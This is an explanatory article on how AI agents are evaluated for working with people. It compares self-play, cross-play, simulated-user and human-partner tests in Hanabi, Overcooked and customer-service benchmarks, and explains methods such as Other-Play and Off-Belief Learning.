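# Self-play scores and human partners: evaluating whether AI agents can work with people

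## What self-play, cross-play and human-partner tests measure

In self-play evaluation, copies of an AI agent fill every role in a joint task, and the team's score becomes the agent's score. Researchers have long tested agents for cooperative games this way, and developers of software assistants now use a similar test in which one language model plays the assistant and another plays the customer. Developers intend many of these agents to work with people, but a high score with copies does not by itself show that an agent can do so.

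In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2019), Lerer, Hu and colleagues tested SPARTA, a search program for the cooperative card game Hanabi, by having two copies play together. The pair averaged 24.61 points out of 25 and finished 75.5% of games with a perfect score. The researchers found no reliable statistics on top human pairs, but very experienced players suggested to them that the best might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games. On that rough comparison, SPARTA looks better than the best people. But the comparison is between two programs playing together and two humans playing together, so it doesn't measure how well SPARTA plays with a human.

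Both SPARTA players start from a "blueprint", a complete strategy that each knows in advance. On its turn, an agent simulates many continuations of each promising move and picks the move with the best average. Its partner then works out what the move reveals by rerunning the same search, with the same random seed, for every set of cards the first player might have seen. When there are too many possibilities, the players postpone this step or fall back on the blueprint. With one hand-written blueprint, a single game took about 90 hours of processor-core time, and no person could do the partner's share of that computation. In a lighter version, only one player searches, but the other must still follow the blueprint exactly. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes perfect knowledge of the partner's strategy, which they consider reasonable for robots working as a team in a factory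 or for self-driving cars from a single company. SPARTA's score of 24.61 is the right one to quote for such a team, but it doesn't show how well SPARTA would play with a person.

### One task, different partners

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Most game agents learn a policy for one game. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) that has instructions and tools, such as the functions of a booking system, and acts over many steps.

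For a two-player task, let J(a, b) be the average score when agent *a* takes the first seat and *b* takes the second. The tests below differ in who *b* is, but they can use the same task and scoring.

| Test | Who fills the other seat |
|---|---|
| Self-play evaluation | A copy of the same agent |
| Cross-play | An agent trained separately, or a different model |
| Test with a human proxy | A model trained on records of human play |
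| Test with a user simulator | A language model told to play the user in a conversation |
| Human-partner test | A real person |

The self-play score is J(a, a), and the human-partner score is the average of J(a, h) over the people *h* who take part. The transfer gap is the self-play score minus the human-partner score, with the same task and scoring rule. The gap can be large even when the partners understand each other, because people make slips, which lower the best score any agent could reach with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) make this point about their cooking game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Finding the cause of a gap therefore takes further tests.

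"Self-play" is also the name of a training method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play training as a process in which the agent controls both players and improves both strategies over many rounds. An agent can be evaluated in self-play without being trained that way. For example, Lerer and colleagues scored SmartBot, a Hanabi program whose strategy a programmer wrote by hand, by having it play with copies of itself. A researcher can also train an agent entirely in self-play and then test it with a person.

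Cross-play is the easiest way to test agents with partners that aren't copies of themselves. A researcher trains the same kind of agent several times from different random starting points and pairs each resulting agent with every other. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) arrange the scores in a square grid, where row *i* and column *j* hold the score of agent *i* in the first seat with agent *j* in the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Eight training runs give 8 self-play scores and 56 cross-play scores. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how much worse the agents do with separately trained partners of the same type. This difference resembles the transfer gap, but it is measured without human partners.

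The experimenter decides how unfamiliar the partners in cross-play are. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method from cross-play between methods. Pairing agents from one method is easy and leaves little to the experimenter's choice, but it cannot show whether they would cooperate with agents from another. Pairing across methods is a broader test, but the result depends on which methods the experimenter includes. Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people, reasoning that if agents from two runs of the same training method cannot cooperate with each other, neither is likely to cooperate with a human. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence about play with people than failure is, because agents from one method may share habits that no person has.

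Zero-shot coordination, one of two further terms for the ability these tests try to measure, means working well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. In the strict version of the problem, posed by Hu and colleagues, separate designers agree on a learning method in advance but cannot agree on the strategies it will produce. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) specifies that they cannot agree on random seeds either. Hu and colleagues compare the designers to car makers whose self-driving cars must deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic. The strict version therefore assumes that the partner prepared for strangers in the same way, which a human partner has not done.

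Ad hoc teamwork is broader and covers cooperation with unfamiliar teammates of any kind, including people, without prior agreement. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist and may not share a language. The paper also proposed a test in which the evaluator draws a task and a team that can do it, replaces a randomly chosen member with the agent under test, and records the team's score. The evaluator then repeats this with a rival agent, keeping the task and the remaining teammates the same. After many rounds, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool of teammates, so a pool made up of programs only shows how well the agents work with programs.

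A human proxy is an artificial partner meant to behave like a person, so that researchers don't have to recruit people for each test. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together and trained a model to predict, from the state of the game, what a person would do next. They then used the model as the agent's partner. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies for Hanabi because trials with people are costly and hard to reproduce. A proxy's usefulness still depends on how closely it resembles the people it replaces.

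### Hanabi

Hanabi is a game for two to five players who win or lose together. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The game is hard because players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, set out the rules in full when they proposed the game as a benchmark. On each turn a player does one of three things:

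- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws another and wins back a token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card down. If it comes next on its stack, it stays there. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make that impossible.

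The team never has enough hints to identify every useful card outright, so players have to read more into a hint than it literally contains. Suppose a teammate points to one card in your hand and tells you only that it is red. You do not know its number, but you can infer that it is playable now, because otherwise they would have had no reason to spend a token on it. Reading the hint this way is a convention, meaning a rule that goes beyond what the task or the literal message dictates. Copies of an agent share all their conventions automatically, but a stranger may read the same hint differently.

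Researchers score a lost game in two ways. Under the strict rule, which is the published one, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Under the partial rule, it keeps its points. A pair with 15 cards on the stacks at its third mistake therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 15 under the partial one. Bard and colleagues use the strict rule and note that much earlier research used the partial one. Dizdarević and colleagues also use the strict rule. Hu and colleagues use the partial rule, which they think suits first meetings better.

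The choice of scoring rule hardly matters for a pair as strong as two copies of SPARTA. Their average of 24.61 is 0.39 points short of perfect. About 24.5% of their games were imperfect, and each of those lost at least one point, which accounts for 0.245 of the shortfall. If the strict rule applied, the remaining 0.145 could cover zeros in at most 0.6% of games. But the average of a pair that often loses its third life can drop by many points when the rule changes from partial to strict. Subtracting a human-partner score under the partial rule from a self-play score under the strict rule therefore makes the transfer gap look smaller than it is.

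### Overcooked

For the second game, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the score is the total after 400 timesteps. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, such as a pot or a counter.

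The cooks have to time their actions and divide the work without sending messages, but they have no hidden cards to guess. The difficulty changes with the layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them all the way round, but only if the other cook is there to pick them up.

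### When a language model plays the user

Tests of LLM agents often include a second participant too, the user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. In one task, the simulated customer has instructions to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whatever saves the most money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent can't see these instructions and has to find out what she wants by asking. It has the company's policy document and a set of database tools, and the customer can't see it using them. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent told the customer the figures she needed.

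This resembles self-play evaluation because language models play both roles and no person takes part. Yao and colleagues refined each customer's instructions by running an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, reading the conversation and rewording the instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. Their simulated customer ran on GPT-4, so closely related models also played both roles while the tasks were being written.

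Testing an AI assistant with a simulated customer is not self-play in the strict sense. Two copies of a Hanabi agent have the same policy and the same job. The customer and the assistant have different jobs and different information, and only the assistant has tools, so even one model playing both roles would amount to two different agents. Often the models differ as well. Yao and colleagues used the same GPT-4 customer to test assistants built on a dozen models from several companies. The test was close to self-play when the assistant was GPT-4 Turbo and nearer to cross-play when it was Claude 3 Opus.

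Researchers can also have a person play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They kept the agent and the scoring the same, as a fair comparison of partners requires. The scripts need adapting because they were written for a machine. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes the same problem in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where one script tells the customer to be "a mysterious person" who reveals little. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed such stage directions for human participants and kept the goals and constraints on which success depends. Participants could then behave in their own way, and how well simulators imitate that behavior is a separate empirical question.

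### Why developers test with copies and simulators

The appeal of testing without human partners is mostly practical. Bard and colleagues report that a turn of Hanabi takes about 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and they recommend averaging scores over at least 1,000 games. The two-player human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released last about 65 turns each. At that length, the game software needs under seven seconds to run 1,000 games, plus the time the agents take to compute their moves. SPARTA's 90 core-hours show that computing moves can take a lot of processor time, but nobody has to recruit or schedule a partner.

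Tests with copies can also be repeated. A researcher can fix the shuffle of the deck, change one thing about the agent and play the same games again. τ-bench relies on this repeatability to measure consistency. One of its scores is the chance that an agent succeeds in *all* of several independent attempts at the same task. A simulated customer starts each attempt with no memory of the last one, whereas a person asked to return the same item eight times would soon know what the assistant was going to ask.

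Bard and colleagues list other difficulties of testing with people, including finding players and collecting enough games before they tire. Human partners also pick up cues that aren't part of the rules, such as eye movements or how long someone takes to decide. Using records from online game rooms instead would give a biased picture of how people play, because players there often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

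## Theory: why a strategy that suits copies can fail with strangers

Self-play training has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Hanabi and Overcooked are common-payoff games, in which every player receives the same score. Practice with copies prepares an agent for strangers much better in zero-sum games than in common-payoff games.

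### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*. A first player who uses an equilibrium strategy wins at least *v* on average against any opponent, and a second player who uses one loses at most *v* on average. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is zero, and a player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone.

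Suppose two laboratories solve the same zero-sum game separately and find different equilibria, (a, b) and (a′, b′). If a plays b′, a wins at least the game's value, *v*, and b′ concedes at most *v*, so the result is exactly *v*. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that optimal strategies in these games are therefore interchangeable. If self-play training reaches an equilibrium, the agent is guaranteed a minimum payoff even against opponents it has never met.

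*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why training also affects weaknesses differently in zero-sum and cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, each copy gains by attacking the other's weaknesses, so practice exposes them and further training repairs them. In a cooperative game, such an attack lowers the shared score, so the copies learn to avoid each other's weaknesses without repairing them, and a stranger can still expose them.

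Common-payoff games often have several best joint strategies, and one player's part in one strategy may not work with the other player's part in another. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two robots heading towards each other. They pass safely if both follow the rule "swerve right" or both follow "swerve left". Self-play training settles on one of these rules at random. Robots from separate training runs therefore crash half the time, although each always passes its own copy safely.

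In the notation of the previous section, where J(a, b) is the average team score of agents *a* and *b*, self-play training looks for the agent that maximises

J(a, a).

This objective does not include scores with any other partner. If several strategies tie for the highest J(a, a), a training run finds one of them by chance, and nothing in the objective favors the one that strangers would understand.

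In 2023, Yu and colleagues measured how closely a Hanabi agent's score is related to how much its partner resembles the copy it trained with. They trained 30 agents, ten with each of three self-play methods, and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they counted how often the new partner made the move that the agent's own copy would have made in the same position. This similarity correlated with the score at between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the training method. The 900 pairings include each agent with itself, which strengthens the correlation somewhat, and a correlation does not show that the differing moves caused the lost points. Still, the result is what one would expect from agents trained only to maximize J(a, a).

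### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, the team scores that lever's value, and otherwise it scores nothing. When all ten levers are worth 1.0 and have no labels, the players can only guess, and they score 1/10 on average.

If the payment on one lever drops to 0.9, two copies trained together settle on one of the nine levers that still pay 1.0, and they score 1.0 every time. An agent from another training run also settles on one of those nine, but it picks the same one only one time in nine. Independently trained pairs therefore score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Two players with no prior agreement can both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest, and they then score 0.9.

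| Partner | Score from settling on a 1.0 lever | Score from the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| An agent from another self-play training run | 0.11 | 0 |
| Someone who picks the only distinct lever | 0 | 0.9 |

Self-play training never settles on the 0.9 lever, because copies can always score more by agreeing on a 1.0 lever. Choosing the 0.9 lever therefore scores zero with a stranger trained by self-play. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best reply to a population of such agents is to pick a 1.0 lever at random, though this scores only 0.11 on average.

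The best choice depends on the probability *q* that the partner picks the 0.9 lever. If the partner otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9*q* on average and any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The 0.9 lever is better once *q* exceeds 1/9.1, or about 11%, so a player needs only a modest expectation that the partner will reason the same way.

People do not always reason this way. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) ran a similar game in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with four options that paid 10 and one that paid 9. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report that large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, while people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, suggest that players may choose the 9 because they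 can't tell the 10s apart and see only two options, "any 10" and "the 9". Two players who both choose "any 10" match a quarter of the time and average 2.5, so the 9 looks much better.

The difference between the cities may come from the other questions in each session. In Amsterdam, the natural answer to many of these was the odd one out, which might have prepared people to notice the 9. This explanation is speculative, but the results matter for anyone designing a partner. With people who choose evenly among the five options, a 10 earns 2.0 on average and the 9 earns 1.8, so the choice that suited most people in Amsterdam was slightly worse than the alternatives in Nottingham.

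### Other-Play

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, looks for strategies like choosing the 0.9 lever. It starts from a game's relabellings, the ways to rename its states, observations and actions without changing how it works or its rewards. In the lever game, these are all the ways to shuffle the nine 1.0 levers among themselves. The 0.9 lever keeps its place in every shuffle because no other lever has the same reward. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways to rename the five colours.

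If φ is one of these relabellings, φ(a) is the agent that plays *a*'s strategy with the names changed. Other-Play maximises

J_OP(a) = the average of J(a, φ(a)) over all relabellings φ.

An agent that always pulls lever 3 therefore trains with partners that pull lever 3, lever 7 and so on, and averages 1/9. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever averages 0.9 because all its partners pull that lever too.

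This average also predicts the score when two designers use the method separately. Renaming everything in the same way for both players doesn't change their score, so J(a, b) = J(φ(a), φ(b)). Applying a random relabelling φ₁ to both players therefore turns J(a, φ₂(a)) into J(φ₁(a), φ₁φ₂(a)) without changing its value. As φ₂ runs through all the relabellings, so does φ₁φ₂, in a different order. The Other-Play score therefore equals the average score of two players who each received an independent random relabelling of the same strategy, as happens when two designers have no common names for the levers.

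The trainer gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game. One Hanabi player may see a red card where its partner sees a blue one. A code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" stops working, so the agents can't learn to depend on it. In 2020 Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to agents trained with SAD, a leading self-play method of the time. Without it, the agents averaged 23.97 points with their copies and 2.52 with separately trained partners. With it, they averaged 23.93 with copies and 15.32 with separately trained partners.

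The remaining gap of more than eight points has at least two possible sources. First, some private codes still work after the colours are relabelled. For example, one of the Other-Play agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Second, several strategies can tie for the highest Other-Play score, a possibility missing from the original proof.

Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated such a tie with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score +1 for matching and −1 for differing, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. The levers have no labels, so the players have to choose at random in the first round, and they average zero. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they differed, they choose at random again. Either plan averages 0.5 for the whole game, since half the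 pairs match in the first round and gain a point in the second. Both plans score the same under Other-Play. But when an agent that repeats meets an agent that switches, every match in the first round is followed by a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. In their experiments, separate training runs produced both plans.

They showed that an agreed tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem. In their experiments, this rule was a scoring function computed by a neural network with a fixed random seed, which all the designers had to share. They found the solution unsatisfying because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such arbitrary agreements. People might favour repeating because it is simpler, but Other-Play has no such preference built in.

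Other-Play requires the designer to supply the relabellings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these is computationally hard in a complicated game. The argument that Other-Play is optimal also assumes that the partner trained with the same method and that the two share no meaningful labels. Neither assumption holds for a human partner. Bardsley and Ule recall the economist Thomas Schelling's informal trials, in which people who had to meet in New York without a plan most often named Grand Central Station. An option that stands out like this is called a focal point, and Other-Play ignores the names that make it stand out.

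Other-Play can still help with people. In a small trial by Hu and colleagues, participants scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with one trained by ordinary self-play. But its advantage among AI partners has varied. When Yu and colleagues added Other-Play to three training methods, average scores between independently trained Hanabi agents fell in all three cases, such as from 14.12 to 11.35 with SAD. The size of each drop is uncertain because there were only ten agents per method, but there was no sign of the large improvement among AI partners that Hu and colleagues found.

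### Off-Belief Learning

Relabelling removes codes that depend on arbitrary names. Off-Belief Learning, the method proposed in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), deals with the meanings that players read into each other's moves. It begins with a fixed policy π₀, such as one that moves at random, and trains a new policy π₁. To estimate how good a move is, the training procedure goes through these steps:

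1. Take everything the player has observed so far.
2. Work out how likely each possible hidden state is, *assuming that π₀ made all the past moves*.
3. Draw one of these states and try the move there.
4. Play out the rest of the game, *with both players following π₁*.
5. Use the resulting score to update the estimate, and shift π₁ towards the moves with the highest estimates.

At the start of a Hanabi game, all the stacks are empty, so only 1s are playable. A partner points to one of your cards and says that it is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if the partner picked the hint at random, the chance that your card is playable is roughly 3 in 10, leaving aside the cards you can see elsewhere. Playing it would usually lose a life, so π₁ learns to wait. If the partner says instead that the card is a 1, it is playable whatever its color, so π₁ learns to play it. A policy that relies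 only on the literal content of hints is called grounded.

The switch from π₀ to π₁ in step 4 makes hints worth giving. A partner that continued to play at random would ignore a hint, so the agent would have little reason to use a hint token. Because the simulated partner follows π₁ after the switch, training rewards the agent for a hint that lets the partner play a card safely.

The method also avoids a problem with self-play training, in which separate runs can end in different policies by chance. At the last move of a turn-based game, the best choice depends only on the rules and on what π₀ implies about the hidden cards. That choice then determines the best second-to-last move, and so on back to the start. If ties are always broken the same way, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, so two laboratories that start from the same π₀ should get the same policy.

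A designer can repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. The second-level policy treats past moves as those of a grounded player, who tends to give helpful hints, so when its partner mentions a card, it can infer that the card is probably useful. Each further level adds a layer of inference, and conventions develop from the literal meaning of moves in a repeatable order.

Two agents can understand each other this way only if they have the same starting policy and compatible levels. A person may have learned Hanabi from friends who treat a red hint as an instruction to play the card. A grounded agent won't play that card, which will confuse the person. People also revise their reading of a partner during a game, which a fixed assumption about past moves doesn't capture. The method doesn't help in the lever game either, because both players choose at once. With no past moves to reinterpret,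 Off-Belief Learning becomes ordinary self-play training.

There is also a practical problem in large games, where the agent relies on a trained model to carry out step 2. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this model is applied to situations unlike those in its training data, and that any neural-network policy can have the same problem with new partners. The theorem about a unique policy doesn't guarantee that the trained network will respond sensibly to moves that only a person would make.

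### Splitting the transfer gap

Because agents can fail with other AI agents as well as with people, it is useful to divide the transfer gap in two. Let S be an agent's self-play score, X its average score with a chosen set of other AI partners, and H its human-partner score. Then

S − H = (S − X) + (X − H).

The first bracket is the score lost when an agent moves from copies to other AI partners, and the second is the further loss when it moves to people. Suppose an agent scores 24 with copies, 14 with other AI agents and 9 with people. Its transfer gap of 15 splits into 10 and 5. If it had scored only 6 with the other agents, the split would be 18 and −3, meaning that people were better partners for it than those agents.

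This split does not identify causes. X depends on which AI partners the researcher picks, so a different set moves points from one bracket to the other while the agent, the people and the total gap stay the same. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues' agents trained with a method called VDN averaged 7.70 points with one another and 9.97 with agents from two other methods. Switching from the first set of partners to the second would move 2.27 points between the brackets. Researchers who report the split therefore have to specify which AI partners they used.

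### The best score any agent could reach

Human mistakes alone can produce a large transfer gap. In a hypothetical 20-round task, a screen shows two players which button to press, and the team earns a point whenever both press it. The players need no convention. Agent A always presses the correct button. A human partner makes a mistake in 30% of rounds. Agent B and its copy misread the screen in the same four rounds.

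| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 20 | 16 |
| Human-partner score | 14 | 11.2 |
| Transfer gap | 6 | 4.8 |
| Best score any agent could reach with this person | 14 | 14 |
| Shortfall from that best score | 0 | 2.8 |

Agent A has the larger transfer gap but is the better partner. Its gap of 6 comes entirely from the person's slips, and no other agent could recover those points. Agent B has a smaller gap because its errors lower its self-play score too.

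The last row of the table is the measure that separates the agents. For a given group of people, let M be the highest average score that any single agent could reach with them. The agent may adapt to each person during play, but it starts without knowing which of them it has met. The shortfall is M − H. Lauffer and colleagues use the standard term "best response" for a strategy that earns the most possible with a given partner, so the shortfall is how far an agent falls below a best response to that group. The transfer gap then divides in another way:

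S − H = (S − M) + (M − H).

The first bracket is how far the best possible agent's score with the new partner falls below this agent's self-play score. The second is how much of the lost score a better agent could recover.

An agent can have a shortfall of zero and still coordinate poorly with its partners. An agent that always picks the same 10 would score 10 with its copy and about 2 with one of the people in Nottingham, a transfer gap of 8. Most of its attempts to match a person would fail. But if people really choose evenly and no one can communicate, no other agent would do better, so its shortfall would be zero.

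M is easy to calculate in these examples because they specify exactly how people behave. In a game like Hanabi, nobody knows M. A researcher can test several agents, and perhaps expert humans, with the same group of people and take the highest average score as a lower bound on M, since an untested partner might do better. Apart from sampling error, the agent's shortfall is at least the difference between that average and its own score.

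### Two predictions for language models

The game agents described above learned from play alone, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote, which suggests that the transfer gap should be smaller for language models. Human writing records what people take a remark to imply and which landmark strangers are likely to choose to meet at. A model that has learned these conventions can use the labels that Other-Play ignores, and it may agree with people for the same reasons that people agree with each other.

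The argument for the opposite prediction is that copies of a model have identical weights, so they have the same tendencies when given the same prompt, including any that people lack. Suppose a model picks the first of five listed options 90% of the time, wherever the options come from. Two copies then agree at least 81% of the time, but a copy matches a person who is equally likely to choose any of the five only 20% of the time. The habit works as a convention between copies, so it raises the self-play score without helping a human partner.

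Both effects can be present in one model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120B often agreed with one another about as reliably as people do, but relied on the order of the options where people relied on shared culture.

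## Trials with people: game agents trained by self-play

The most direct test of the theory in the previous section is to pair people with agents trained by self-play. Researchers ran the best-known trials between 2019 and 2022, using the games Overcooked and Hanabi.

### Overcooked with a human proxy and with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared three agents that used the same learning algorithm but trained with different partners. The self-play agent trained with copies of itself. The population-trained agent was one of a group of three that trained in every pairing. After each round, an altered copy of the best agent in the group replaced the worst. The human-aware agent trained with a model of human play.

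To build that model, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen, split them randomly into two sets and trained an imitation model on each set. The human-aware agent practised with the first model. The second served as a human proxy for testing, because a test with the first would have shown only that the agent could play with its own practice partner. In most kitchens, an agent that practised with the human model from the start left the cooking to the model and never learned to play well, so training there began with self-play and shifted gradually to the human model.

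Each type of agent had a separate version for each of five kitchens, three of which were described earlier. The other two are Asymmetric Advantages, where one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup, and Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter and collide if they choose opposite directions.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the proxy, they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play, and the human-aware agent did much better. To find out whether the proxy's mistakes explained the drop, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy. Its score estimates M, the best that any agent could reach with that partner. This estimate was lower than the self-play scores, so the proxy's weaknesses explained part of the drop. But the self-play agent scored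 well below the estimate with the proxy, so an agent better suited to the proxy could have recovered some of the lost points.

A human model can also hurt an agent that relies on it too closely. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested a program that chose its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when its model was the exact proxy, but with the other imitation model it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

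For the trial with people, the researchers recruited 60 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = .01) but weaker than with the proxy.

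The advantage over the self-play agent also depended on which games were counted. The researchers removed 41 games, many because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage just missed significance (p = .06). There are good reasons to drop such games, but the researchers decided to do so after inspecting the data, and real users also test an agent's limits.

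### Do people adapt to the agent?

Carroll and colleagues guessed that the effect was weaker because people adapt and the proxy can't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, it usually played as if traffic would go in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. Learning an agent's habits helps most when the habits are strange, so adaptation would help the self-play agent more and reduce the human-aware agent's advantage.

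At least two other factors could each have made the effect look weaker with people, even if nobody adapted. The human-aware agent's practice partner and the proxy were the same kind of model, built from similar games, so the test with the proxy probably favored that agent more than a test with people would. The researchers also improved their training settings after the human trial and updated only the simulated results, so the agents in the two comparisons were slightly different.

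The difference can be large with people too. In *Interaction Flexibility in Artificial Agents Teaming with Humans*, Nalepka, Gregory-Dunsmore and colleagues (2021) tested Carroll and colleagues' self-play and human-aware agents with psychology students in a modified Coordination Ring. The 42 students in the analysis played three two-minute rounds with each agent. They served an average of 10.29 soups per round with the human-aware agent and 7.57 with the self-play agent. Both players stood still 28% of the time in games with the self-play agent, compared with 20% with the human-aware agent. However, the study used only one kitchen, and the human-aware agent had already done well there in the original trial.

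A better test of adaptation would follow people's scores over several games with an agent that never changes, since any improvement must come from the person. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with one fixed agent and three with another. Scores rose from the first set to the second, but the partner changed between sets, so people were probably getting better at the game or the interface in general. The rise within each set comes closer to measuring adaptation to one partner, and it was not quite statistically significant (p = .061).

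*CooT* (2025) later ran longer series, in which 36 people played eight rounds of Overcooked in a row with each of four agents. The main agent, also called CooT, adjusts its play based on earlier rounds, so its scores reflect both the agent's learning and the person's. It is plausible that the effect was weaker in 2019 because people adapted to the self-play agents, but these trials don't establish how much adaptation contributed.

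### Splitting the gap in Hanabi

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested two Hanabi bots with 20 people from a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with a bot trained by ordinary self-play and one with an Other-Play bot, in random order, and they were told nothing about either bot. Two people played each shuffle of the deck, one with each bot, so neither bot got easier cards.

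People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play bot (standard error 1.18) and 15.75 with the Other-Play bot (standard error 1.23). The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 shuffles, tied on two and did worse on three. Teams lost all three lives in 17 games with the self-play bot and in nine with the Other-Play bot.

The self-play bot had averaged 23.99 with its copy and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. Its transfer gap was therefore 14.84 points:

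23.99 − 9.15 = (23.99 − 20.99) + (20.99 − 9.15) = 3.00 + 11.84.

The drop from self-play to cross-play was only about a fifth of the total loss. With 20 games, the human-partner score could easily be two points too high or too low, but the drop from cross-play to human partners would still be much larger than the first drop. Testing with more varied AI partners would have shown more of the loss. Hu and colleagues also trained similar agents with several network designs, and these averaged only 17.65 with one another. If that figure replaced the cross-play score of 20.99, the first drop would be about 6.3 points and the second about 8.5.

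Club players make mistakes, so some of the 14.84 points may have been unattainable for any agent. But the same people scored 6.60 points more with the Other-Play bot, so the self-play bot fell at least that far short of the best possible score with them, apart from sampling error.

The Other-Play bot also had a substantial transfer gap, at about 8.3 points. Agents of its type averaged 24.06 with copies of themselves and 22.07 with one another, so roughly 2 points of the gap appeared with AI partners and 6.3 only with people. Other-Play removed much of the loss with human partners, but the bot still did far worse with people than its good cross-play scores suggested.

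These trial scores use the partial rule. Under the strict rule, 17 of the self-play bot's games would have scored zero, and its average would have been at most 3.75.

### Team scores and preferences

People may prefer a partner they score lower with. In a 2021 trial, Siu and colleagues paired 29 people with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, the hand-written program mentioned earlier. Participants did not know which agent was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71), although a trial this small could miss a moderate difference.

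Participants clearly preferred SmartBot to the Other-Play agent. They also trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and only 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating.

The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations and lose that advantage when their partner is unpredictable.

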